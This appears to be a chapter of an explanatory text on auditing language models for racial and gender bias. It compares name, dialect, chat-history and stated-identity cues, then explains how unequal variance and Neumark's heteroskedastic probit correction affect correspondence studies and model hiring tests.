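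The ratings in these lists also come from people, and a model may have different associations. The researcher should therefore ask the model, in separate prompts, to guess the parents' education, the applicant's age and the country of birth for each name. Each prompt should include the same résumé, since a law degree may override whatever the name suggests. This is the placebo test that Dafoe and colleagues recommend. If the average guesses about a trait differ between the groups, information equivalence has failed on that trait. Landgrave and Weller wanted to question their legislators in this way, but the legislators wouldn't answer questions about race, so the researchers used online raters instead. A model may also refuse, and its answers about class may not reflect what influences its rating. Still, asking five models four such questions about forty names takes only 800 prompts, compared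 with the 40,726 in Vohra and Ravikiran's study.

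## Names compared with dialect, chat history and stated identity

A model can learn someone's race from their name, a direct statement, a dialect associated with that race, or hints in earlier messages. A test that measured how a model treats Black people in general would give the same result with any of these cues. Early studies each used only one or two cues, and their results conflict.

### Stated race and dialect in early studies

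Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. "Yes" was always the favorable answer. One set of prompts stated the person's age, race and gender. The other gave the age and a name, such as Jalen Washington. The researchers ran both sets on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and scored each group against a 60-year-old White man:

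$$score = \log\frac{p(yes)}{1-p(yes)} - \log\frac{p_0(yes)}{1-p_0(yes)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of a yes for the White man. If it is 50 percent, a score of +1 means the other person has a 73 percent chance of a yes. When the prompts stated race and gender, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and every non-White group. When names conveyed race and gender instead, the advantages by race were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

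Dialect gave a much harsher result. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The researchers showed twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in Standard American English, such as one saying that bad dreams "be feelin too real" and its counterpart saying that they "feel too real". The prompts never mentioned race. The models had to judge defendants from such texts alone, and they convicted 68.7 percent of the African American English speakers and 62.1 percent of the others. When sentencing murderers, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English speakers and 22.8 percent for the others. Yet when the researchers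 asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "passionate" and "intelligent", while those for speakers of the dialect included "suspicious" and "aggressive".

These studies used different models and asked for different decisions, so the cue may not be why their results differ. To find out, researchers have to give one model the same task with several cues.

### One set of questions, four kinds of cue

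Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, did this with 14.8 million prompts. Each prompt asked, in the first person, whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether an employer or landlord had broken the law. The answer had to be yes, no or a number. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender. They tested Meta's LLaMA-3.1 8B, the open-source OLMo2-7B, and a December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off.

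The four cues entered the prompt in different ways:

- A first name appeared in a note such as "[MEMORY: User name is Tyrone]". The names came from three published lists, with 50 names for each combination of race and gender.
- A stated identity appeared in the same kind of note, such as "User is a Black male".
- For chat history, the researchers placed an earlier conversation by a real Black or White user before the question. They took these conversations from two datasets.
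- For dialect, another model translated the question itself into African American English. A native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two.

For each question $i$ and cue $c$, the researchers subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with it:

$$D_{ic} = \bar{Y}_{ic} - \bar{Y}_{i0}$$

They then correlated these shifts across questions. Two cues for Black users have a correlation of 1 if they shift the same answers in the same direction and in the same proportions.

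| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, two name lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, two sources of chat history | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same race, chat history and other cues | 0.70 |
| Black users, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The last two rows show the main finding, that the kind of cue affected the answers more than the group it was meant to signal. A Black name and a White name shifted the answers in nearly the same way, but a Black name and a Black user's chat history shifted them differently.

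Black names and White names also correlated at about 0.99, so much of the 0.99 correlation between name lists may reflect the memory note, which is the same for everyone. The method also raises the correlations somewhat, because every shift is measured against the same no-cue answers and shares any chance error in them. However, each question had only one dialect translation but hundreds of name versions, so the dialect shifts contain more chance variation, which lowers their correlation with the other shifts.

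Tonneau and colleagues also compared Black and White users in a way that doesn't depend on these correlations. For each of the nine combinations of model and task, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave statistically clear results in opposite directions. The same was true of gender. A test with only one cue would have contradicted the direction that most cues supported in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender.

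Many of these reversals are small. LLaMA's ratios for legal advice ran from 0.950 to 1.000, so one of the two opposing results reflects a difference of less than a tenth of a percent. With millions of prompts, even a difference that small can be statistically significant. Other ranges were wider. GPT-5.2's ratios ran from 0.959 to 1.024 for legal advice and from 0.993 to 1.077 for health advice. The majority result is also a questionable reference, because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were name lists, which tend to agree with one another. Dialect departed from the majority most often, but its results aren't necessarily wrong for that reason.

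Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, using seven models and six cues. Their correlations between cues are higher, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the answers themselves rather than their shifts from a baseline. Questions that nearly always get a yes raise such a correlation whatever effect the cue has. They also tested 24 combinations of task and trait (age, gender or race) for significant differences between groups. They found differences in 20 combinations when the user stated the trait, in 9 with a real person's chat history, and in 1 with a name in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A researcher who used only names in the system prompt would therefore have found almost no bias in these models.

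### How strongly a cue suggests the group

One explanation is that the models detect some cues more often than others. Tonneau and colleagues measured this by giving the models the same prompts and asking whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table gives the percentage of Black-cue prompts for which the model answered "Black".

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | OLMo-2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
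| Stated identity | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6–35.6 |
| Chat history (range over two sources) | 0.1–1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The figures for names are far below those from the Texas study, where most models identified the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. That study used full names that a classifier had picked as distinctive. Here the models received only first names, and one list of Black men's names includes Jackson, Marcus and Vernon. GPT-5.2 did best on the list with names such as Jamarcus and Tyquan.

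To see what a weak cue does to a test, let $\rho$ be the advantage of being thought White, as in the formula for names and class. Let $s_c$ be how much more often the model takes the user for Black under the Black version of cue $c$ than under the White version, and let $b_c$ be the effect of everything else that differs between the two versions. The gap in favor of White users is then

$$gap_c = s_c\,\rho + b_c$$

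A weak cue shrinks the measured effect, as with the less recognizable names above. For a name with $s_c = 0.10$, the measured effect is only a tenth of $\rho$, so finding no gap with that name reveals little about how the model would respond if it inferred the person's race.

But a weak cue can only shrink a gap, not reverse it. If $b_c$ were zero for every cue and $\rho$ were the same for all of them, every gap would have the same sign. The reversals therefore mean that the cues change something besides perceived race, or that the model's response to race depends on which cue conveys it.

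OLMo-2 never identified a dialect user as Black, yet its dialect gaps were the largest of any model, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 across the three tasks. The simpler explanation is that it was responding to the wording rather than to race, though a model may well pick up on race without saying so when asked.

### What dialect and chat history change besides race

Tonneau and colleagues summarized each prompt's wording by its Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates from word and sentence length how many years of school a reader needs. Chat histories raised the grade level by about five and memory notes by one or two, while dialect lowered it by 0.7. In a regression, grade level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. The race the model inferred predicted them in seven, and in those seven it was a stronger predictor than the race the researchers had cued.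 In GPT-5.2's salary advice, for example, inferring that a user was Black was associated with a recommendation $1,239 higher, compared with $238 for the cued race.

These coefficients are suggestive but don't establish causation. The researchers assigned the cues but not the model's guesses, and whatever leads a model to guess "Black" may also affect its advice directly. The regression also doesn't control for the type of cue, so the coefficient on grade level may reflect any other difference between a long chat and a short note. When the researchers added five more measures of wording, such as length and politeness, the estimated effect of inferred race on LLaMA's legal advice fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.4.

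A dialect cue also changes the wording of the request. "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". A model that took "done had" to mean that the problem was over could give different medical advice for reasons unrelated to race. Dialect also varies with formality, region and class. It has no White version, so the comparison is with standard English, which many Black Americans write, especially in job applications. The comparison therefore measures how a model treats two ways of writing that the same person may use.

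Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found a flaw in the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. Paid online workers had translated the originals into standard English, with instructions to correct the punctuation, spell out acronyms, remove emoticons and keep all swear words except one racial slur. But in over 10 percent of the pairs, the original contains more swearing than the translation. A model could therefore judge the writer of the original more harshly because of swearing or sloppy punctuation rather than dialect.

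The translation problem weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. Hofmann and colleagues also compared unpaired tweets originally written in each dialect, which avoids the problem, and got largely the same results. They also tested individual features, such as "finna" for the near future or "ain't" as a negative, and each one alone evoked the stereotypes. The exact conviction rates are less certain than the finding that these models are biased against speakers of the dialect.

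Later models still show dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate the same paired tweets on twelve traits. The dialect versions scored lower on intelligence and politeness and higher on aggression. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the differences larger, and the researchers present this as contrary to the earlier finding that models respond more favorably when race is explicit. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues showed the dialect and named it. The 2026 study also used the tweets that Harvey and colleagues criticize.

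Chat histories differ in subject as well as style. One of the two datasets matched Black and White users on their opening message, but the other did not match topics at all. Its conversations range from Coke and Pepsi to credit card debt, and a model that has just discussed someone's debts may give that person different salary advice. Such an effect would be a confound in a study meant to isolate race, but it would also occur when real people use a chatbot.

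### Why stating race may make a model cautious

Developers train models on examples that teach them to respond cautiously when race is mentioned explicitly, so stating a person's race may trigger learned responses that a name doesn't. Tamkin and colleagues suggested this as one possible reason why Claude 2.0 favored Black people, since the model may have overgeneralized from training prompts meant to counter racism. They also suggested that the people who rated the model's answers during training may have had different preferences from the average American voter.

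Hofmann and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while for speakers of the dialect it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models differ in more than this training, so the comparison can't prove that feedback caused the split, but one would expect this pattern if the training had taught GPT-3.5 to respond to the label.

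A model's caution doesn't always help a user who states their race. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, to complete sentences on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused when the request was in African American English. The dialect prompts were chattier than the others ("Yo, I'ma need some help"), so tone may explain part of the difference.

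A more innocent explanation for strong responses to stated identity is that people rarely announce their race before asking an unrelated question, so a model may reasonably treat the statement as a request to take race into account. Weeber and colleagues favor this explanation. In two of their tasks, judging who was at fault in a quarrel and writing about political issues, the differences between Black and White users were in opposite directions for stated identity and chat history.

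The cue that brings out more bias varies among newer models. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) includes questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so a model may fall back on a stereotype. On those questions, open models showed more bias when the text only hinted at a person's group than when it named the group, while three closed models scored almost the same both ways. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that different post-training methods changed bias only a little overall, but that responses to stated identity varied the most. This supports the idea that training partly shapes how models respond to stated identity.

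Researchers still use the 70 decision scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, but newer results based on them should be read with care. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five of the 70 scenarios violate the test's own assumptions, and that the wording of the prompts varies with the person's group. *Compared to What?* (2026) reran the stated-identity prompts on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and found a score of +1.00 for Black people, but rewording the prompt to a similar extent without changing anyone's race shifted the answers about as much.

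### Several cues on one résumé

A real application seldom contains just one cue. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, with a male and a female version for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American applicants. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a line about memberships and languages, and a few descriptive phrases. For example, a woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

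Every model gave the male versions higher average salaries in both roles, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715. From these results alone, the researchers might have reported a bias against women of that size. But they also separated the cues by swapping the phrases between male and female names on 300 résumés, which they tested with four of the models. The table shows the effects in the recruiter role as a percentage of salary, with positive numbers favoring the male cue.

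| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive phrases | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

In the senior role, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only for Llama, while the phrases mattered for all four models. The phrases therefore account for much of the original gap, and for GPT-4o-mini possibly all of it. Some of the phrases convey more than gender, since an employer might pay a technical lead more than a people manager regardless of gender. But if people do describe women and men in these different terms, the combined gap is closer to what applicants would experience.

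The results for race were harder to interpret. Each group's profile had its own line about memberships, and the line for Arab, Asian and Hispanic applicants also mentioned a language, which an employer might value. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group from the full profile. The models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5 percent of the time, but the Native American versions only 48 percent of the time and the White versions 8 percent. The Native American and White versions also tended to get the lowest salaries. The models may have been ranking races or rewarding applications that clearly signaled a minority background.

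### Reporting several cues together

A test that uses one cue supports a claim only about that cue. If the results support it, a study can conclude that GPT-5.2 recommends higher salaries to users with these Black first names than to users with these White ones. The broader claim that GPT-5.2 favors Black users requires similar results from cues that each change different things besides the user's apparent race.

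The right cues to include depend on how people will use the system. Résumés contain names and memberships but seldom dialect or a stated race, so a name is a sensible cue for testing a résumé screener, even though it is a weak signal. Dialect and chat history suit tests of a medical advice chatbot, which routinely receives both. A stated identity is useful in both cases for checking how the model responds when the person's race is unmistakable, as long as nobody presents the result as a forecast of ordinary use.

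Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, rather than a single pooled number. A pooled average depends on how many prompts use each cue, and names made up more than half of their prompts while dialect made up about a tenth of one percent. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the range would be from 0.1 percent less to 1.8 percent more for Black users, depending on the cue. Next to each gap, a study should give how often the model recognized the intended group in each version of the prompt, and list what else differed between versions, such as length, formality and topic. For dialect, it would help to add a rewrite that is equally informal but not associated with any racial group. If the model marks that version down just as much, the penalty is for informality.

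## How unequal variance can create or hide a gap

A correspondence study can find a gap when employers apply no penalty to Black applicants, and it can find none when they do. This can happen even if every employer reads "Lakisha" as a Black woman's name and learns nothing else from it, and random assignment has made the two sets of dossiers alike. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made this argument in 1993, in a critique of audit studies by the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington. In 2012, Neumark wrote that the literature had ignored it.

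Unequal variance is a problem because a callback is a yes-or-no outcome. If employers answered each application with a wage offer instead, a $1,000 penalty against Black applicants would lower their average offer by $1,000, however much the applicants varied. But a callback depends on whether an applicant meets a threshold, and a group's chance of meeting it depends on how widely its members vary as well as on their average.

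### Same average, different spread

The employer knows the stated quality of the dossier, $X$, and has to guess at the unobservables, $U$, such as reliability or tact. Say that the employer calls the applicant back when

$$bX + U + \gamma R > c$$

Here $b$ is the weight of stated quality, $c$ is the bar, $R$ is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one, and $\gamma$ is the discriminatory penalty, which is negative if employers discriminate against Black applicants. The researcher gives every applicant the same $X$. Let $U$ be normally distributed with mean zero in both groups, so that employers expect Black and White applicants to be equally good. Its standard deviation is $\sigma_W$ for White applicants and $\sigma_B$ for Black ones.

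A White applicant gets a callback when $U$ exceeds $c - bX$. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The two callback probabilities are then

$$P_W = \Phi\left(\frac{bX - c}{\sigma_W}\right) \qquad P_B = \Phi\left(\frac{bX + \gamma - c}{\sigma_B}\right)$$

Even with $\gamma = 0$, these differ whenever the spreads differ, unless the dossier is exactly at the bar. The table shows the results for a spread of 1.25 among White applicants and 1 among Black applicants.

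| Stated quality | Penalty | Callbacks, White | Callbacks, Black | Gap in favor of White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | None | 21.2% | 15.9% | 5.3 points |
| One unit above the bar | None | 78.8% | 84.1% | −5.3 points |
| One unit below the bar | 0.2 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 9.7 points |
| One unit above the bar | 0.2 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 0 |

In this example, unstated qualities vary more among White applicants, so more of them have very good ones and more have very bad ones. An applicant with a weak dossier needs very good unstated qualities to succeed, while one with a strong dossier fails only if those qualities are very bad. The group with the larger spread therefore does better with weak dossiers and worse with strong ones. In the last row, the resulting advantage for Black applicants exactly cancels a real penalty against them, so the study finds no discrimination.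 With even stronger dossiers, the gap would favor Black applicants despite the penalty.

The formulas don't explain why callback rates fall between 0 and 100 percent. Every employer reads the same application, so if all of them reasoned alike, either all or none would call back. Neumark suggests two explanations. Employers may differ in how much the unstated qualities matter to them, or each may make its own guess at $U$, as if drawing it from the group's distribution.

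The errors can be large. Neumark simulated 2,000 applicants per group, with no penalty for being Black and spreads of 1.5 for White applicants and 1 for Black applicants. The estimated effect of being Black still ranged from about −10 to +10 percentage points, depending on the strength of the dossiers. By comparison, the gap in Boston and Chicago was about 3 points.

To tell which way a real study errs, a researcher has to know which group has the larger spread and whether the dossiers are below or above the bar. Economists disagree about which group has the larger spread. Early models of statistical discrimination assumed it was Black workers, while Heckman suggested in 1998 that a larger spread among White applicants, together with weak dossiers, would explain the audit results. Neumark considers the strength of the dossiers hard to judge as well, because researchers never see the real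 applicants. Researchers also have reasons to avoid both weak dossiers, which draw too few callbacks to analyze, and strong ones, which can look overqualified. Taken literally, though, the formulas imply that a dossier with a callback rate under 50 percent is below the bar, because $U$ averages zero. Most correspondence studies of hiring have rates well under that, so the group with the larger spread would tend to get more callbacks in them than it would if the spreads were equal.

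### Neumark's correction

If a study's résumés are all of the same quality, it yields only two callback rates, one for each group. These can't determine three unknowns: the résumés' distance from the hiring bar, the penalty one group faces, and the ratio of the two groups' spreads in unobserved characteristics. Neumark's solution is to vary the quality of the résumés. Stated quality matters less in a group with a larger spread, because unobserved characteristics decide more of the cases. The effect of a better résumé in each group therefore helps estimate that group's spread.

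Take the example with a penalty of 0.2, and add a second dossier half a unit below the bar. White callbacks rise from 21.2 to 34.5 percent, and Black callbacks from 11.5 to 24.2 percent. Converted back through $\Phi$, the White rates correspond to $z = -0.8$ and $-0.4$, and the Black rates to $z = -1.2$ and $-0.7$. The same improvement moved the White group by 0.4 and the Black group by 0.5. If employers value the improvement equally in both groups, the difference must come from the spreads:

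$$\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_W} = \frac{b/\sigma_W}{b/\sigma_B} = \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.8$$

Multiplying the Black values by 0.8 puts them on the White scale, at −0.96 and −0.56. Each is 0.16 below the White value for the same dossier, which is the penalty in units of the White spread ($0.2/1.25 = 0.16$). In practice, Neumark uses many résumé details and estimates all the quantities together with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the spread differ by group.

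The method assumes that employers apply a bar, that the unobservables are normally distributed, and that $b$ is the same for both groups. The first two are standard simplifications, although Neumark notes that other hiring rules could lead to other conclusions. The assumption about $b$ matters most, because we can estimate only the ratio $b/\sigma$ from yes-or-no records. A smaller effect of good résumés for Black applicants could mean that their unstated qualities vary more, or that employers give them less credit for the same degree.

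A second invented example shows what happens if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the spread is 1 in both groups and employers treat plain dossiers alike, calling back 2.3 percent of each group. An extra qualification raises the rate to 5.5 percent for White applicants but only to 3.6 percent for Black applicants, because employers give it half as much weight for Black applicants. On the $z$ scale, the gains are 0.4 and 0.2. The correction would give a Black spread twice the White one and a penalty of two standard deviations, even though the spreads are equal and employers treat plain dossiers alike.

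Neumark simulated this mistake by making $b$ larger for White applicants, and his results are more reassuring. The method still found no penalty when there was none, and when there was one, it got the size wrong but the sign right. However, he set the bar at the average of the unobservables, and he notes that the consequences are less clear-cut elsewhere. In a study where 8 percent of applicants hear back, the bar is far above that average.

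A researcher who varies several qualifications can partly check whether only the spreads differ. If so, the ratio of a qualification's effect for White applicants to its effect for Black applicants should be the same for every qualification, whether it is an honor, a computer skill or a year of experience. The researcher can drop qualifications that don't fit. The check is only partial because the ratio would also be constant if employers discounted everything on a Black applicant's résumé by the same fraction.

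### What the correction does to published results

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, better résumés helped White-sounding names much more than Black-sounding ones. Applied to the study's weaker and stronger résumé pools, the two-point calculation above gives gains on the $z$ scale of 0.13 for White-sounding names and 0.04 for Black-sounding names. The spread would therefore have to be more than three times as large among Black applicants, which is hard to believe. The ratio is unreliable because the gain for Black-sounding names, its denominator, was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the calculation could have produced almost any ratio.

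Neumark's full analysis uses about ten résumé details and produces more moderate figures. In his four main versions, the spread is 1.15 to 1.37 times as large for Black applicants as for white applicants. He estimates that the penalty lowers Black callbacks by 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points and the larger spread raises them by 2.8 to 6.2 points, leaving a net gap of about 2.5 points. By these estimates, the original study understated discrimination by half or more.

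But the penalty estimates have standard errors of about 4 points, and only the largest of the four is significant at the 5 percent level. The data are also compatible with equal spreads, in which case the simple estimate of 3 points is right. The correction gives no reason to doubt that employers in Boston and Chicago discriminated, and only weak evidence that they did so more than the simple estimate implies.

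Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the method to every study they could find with suitable data on the traditional grounds of discrimination. They found only ten, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's, because most researchers try to make applicants equally qualified. All ten had reported discrimination against a minority or, in one case, the Malay majority in Malaysia. The table shows nine of the thirteen labor-market estimates and three of the seven for housing. Negative numbers mean fewer positive replies for the group named.

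| Group and country | Simple estimate (points) | Corrected estimate (standard error) | Ratio of spreads, group named to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: Turkish names, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Jobs: Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Jobs: gay men, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Jobs: Malays, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Jobs: Chinese names, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
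| Jobs: Pakistani names, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Jobs: Greek names, Canada | −3.5 | −16.9 (20.8) | 1.54 |
| Jobs: British applicants, Canada | −3.1 | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
| Jobs: Black-sounding names, US | −3.0 | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |
| Housing: Moroccan names, Spain | −13.3 | −13.6 (1.8) | 0.91 |
| Housing: Arab names, Sweden (immediate showing) | −9.1 | −14.6 (4.9) | 1.35 |
| Housing: Black names, US | −9.0 | −9.2 (1.9) | 1.08 |

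All seven housing estimates remained significant. Of the 13 labor-market estimates, six still indicate discrimination, although one of these, the American estimate, is significant only at the 10 percent level. The other seven fell to near zero, lost significance or changed sign.

That count overstates the damage. The estimate for Pakistani names barely changed and the one for Greek names grew nearly fivefold, but both lost statistical significance because the more flexible method is much less precise. For Pakistani names, the standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points. Neumark and Rich acknowledge this trade-off and note that the data for these groups don't reject the simpler model. Six of the thirteen estimates come from a single Canadian study, so they are far from independent tests of the correspondence method. The Malaysian correction implies that the unstated qualities of Malay applicants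 vary only a ninth as much as those of Chinese applicants, which looks more like a failure of the assumptions than a real difference between the groups.

The Belgian result is harder to dismiss. The data there are inconsistent with equal spreads, the qualifications pass the check on their ratios, and the evidence of discrimination disappears after the correction. The correction also removes the odd finding that Canadian employers discriminate against the British.

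Neumark and Rich suggest that the housing results held up because a landlord mainly wants to know whether a tenant can pay, and applicants can state that in an application. An employer has to work with the person for years and cares about many things that aren't on a résumé. If they are right, unequal variance distorts results least when the application includes most of what the decision-maker wants to know.

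### One dossier, then a pool of them

Testing a single language model removes part of this problem. Suppose the model judges the same dossier under two names, at settings that make its answers repeatable. If the answer consistently changes from yes to no, the name caused the change. The answers come from one model, not from many employers who each guess differently at what the dossier leaves out, so unequal variance in those guesses can't have produced the change.

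The problem returns when a researcher averages over many dossiers and reports the difference in yes answers. A model might score a dossier of quality $q$ as $6 + 1.25q$ under the name Emily and as $6 + q$ under the name Lakisha, so that quality affects the score more under Emily's name. If quality in the applicant pool has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the average score is 6 under both names. An employer who interviews everyone scoring above 7 will pass 21.2 percent of the dossiers under Emily's name and 15.9 percent under Lakisha's. With a cutoff of 5, the rates are 78.8 and 84.1 percent. These are the same rates as in the first table, and a researcher could report bias in either direction depending on the cutoff.

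The differences in this example are real. With the bar at 7, dossiers with quality between 0.8 and 1 always pass under the name Emily and fail under the name Lakisha. With the bar at 5, dossiers with quality between −1 and −0.8 fail as Emily and pass as Lakisha. But neither rate measures how the model treats Black applicants in general.

The gap also depends on the applicant pool. If the pool averages $q = 1$, the same model scores Emily a quarter of a point higher on average, and if it averages $q = -1$, the model scores Lakisha higher by the same amount. Two careful studies of this model could therefore find bias in opposite directions because one used strong résumés and the other weak ones.

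A name could also make the model's scores vary more without changing how they depend on quality. The scores could vary between reruns of the same dossier or between dossiers of the same quality. The callback formulas then apply directly, with $\sigma$ as the size of this variation. The name with the more variable scores has an advantage when most of the pool is below the bar and a disadvantage when most of it is above.

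This problem most affects tests that record only yes or no, because the model's threshold for a yes is unknown. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* collected such answers for 6,006 entry-level job ads, with four matched pairs of profiles for each. An older model significantly favored White-sounding names, but none of the newer ones did. Developers may well have removed a penalty on the other names or added a bonus for them. But a newer model may also have a higher or lower threshold for a callback, and if names affect the spread of its judgments, a change in threshold alone could change the gap. Comparing the share of yes answers across the models would be a first check.

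### The Texas ratings at every bar

The 1-to-5 ratings of the Texas teaching applications are more informative, because a researcher can set the cutoff anywhere on the scale. Gaebler and colleagues found that the gaps from swapping names were largest at the highest cutoffs.

That pattern, with minority names getting more top ratings, could come from either a spread effect or a uniform bonus. Suppose a name adds a tenth of a standard deviation to every score. Where half of the applicants pass, the pass rate rises by 4 points. Where 95 percent already pass, it rises by only 1 point, since few applicants are close enough to the bar for the bonus to matter. Low cutoffs in this study let nearly everyone through, since GPT-3.5 gave none of the real applicants a 1 and very few a 2. We would therefore expect an equal bonus to produce small gaps at low cutoffs and larger ones at high cutoffs.

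To tell the two apart, a researcher can convert the pass rates at each cutoff to the $z$ scale, as in Neumark's correction, and subtract:

$$\Phi^{-1}(P_B) - \Phi^{-1}(P_W)$$

If the name only shifts the scores, and the scores are roughly normal, the difference is the same at every cutoff. If the name changes the spread, the difference changes as the cutoff rises and may cross zero. In the Emily and Lakisha example, it goes from +0.2 at a cutoff of 5 to −0.2 at a cutoff of 7. The published percentage gaps alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

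The same study gives reason for caution about adverse impact ratios. For the real, unedited applications, the ratios differed greatly between models, largely because some models give lower scores overall. Gaebler and colleagues found that almost all of the eleven models would fail the "four-fifths rule" at one or more cutoffs. This regulator's rule of thumb flags ratios of 80 percent or lower. Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its ratio at that cutoff was zero.

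The ratio of callback rates can also change with the bar while the difference in points stays the same. In the first table, the gap is 5.3 points both when the rates are 15.9 and 21.2 percent and when they are 78.8 and 84.1 percent. The ratio is 0.75 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, so the rule would flag only the first.

### Do names change the spread of a model's judgments?

The closest evidence comes from *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), which studied summaries that a recruiter might read in place of a résumé. Four models (GPT-4o-mini and three open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families) summarized 1,073 synthetic résumés for matching job ads, each under eight names that covered four racial groups and two genders. Each summary had to restate the applicant's experience in three sentences and judge in a fourth how well it suited the job. After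 filtering, 928,568 summaries remained.

On average, the names changed the length of a summary by less than one token and its tone by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The differences appeared in unusual cases, mostly in the sentence that judged the applicant. For one chief executive job, Llama credited an applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier that rates how far a text presents someone as taking charge gave the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1. Such a large difference in scores for similar phrases suggests that the classifier, as well as the model, is sensitive to small changes in its input.

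To set a fair threshold for unusual cases, the researchers first ran each prompt twice with the same name and found the difference that only 5 percent of these reruns exceeded. In the three open models, name swaps exceeded this threshold more often than reruns did, and several groups appeared among the unusual cases 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as reruns alone would predict. In GPT-4o-mini, name swaps exceeded the threshold about as often as reruns did.

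They then had two judge models score each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. The judges saw either the synthetic résumé, the judging sentence from Gemma's summary of it, or the full summary.

| Judge | Material | Sets of eight names with scores at least 2 points apart | Pairs of names on opposite sides of a bar of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Judging sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
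| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Judging sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the judging sentence, the group differences vanished or became negligible, so an auditor who compared group averages would pass this arrangement and fail the first. Yet scores for a single applicant varied most in this arrangement, especially at bars from about 4 to 8, where the decision could most easily go either way.

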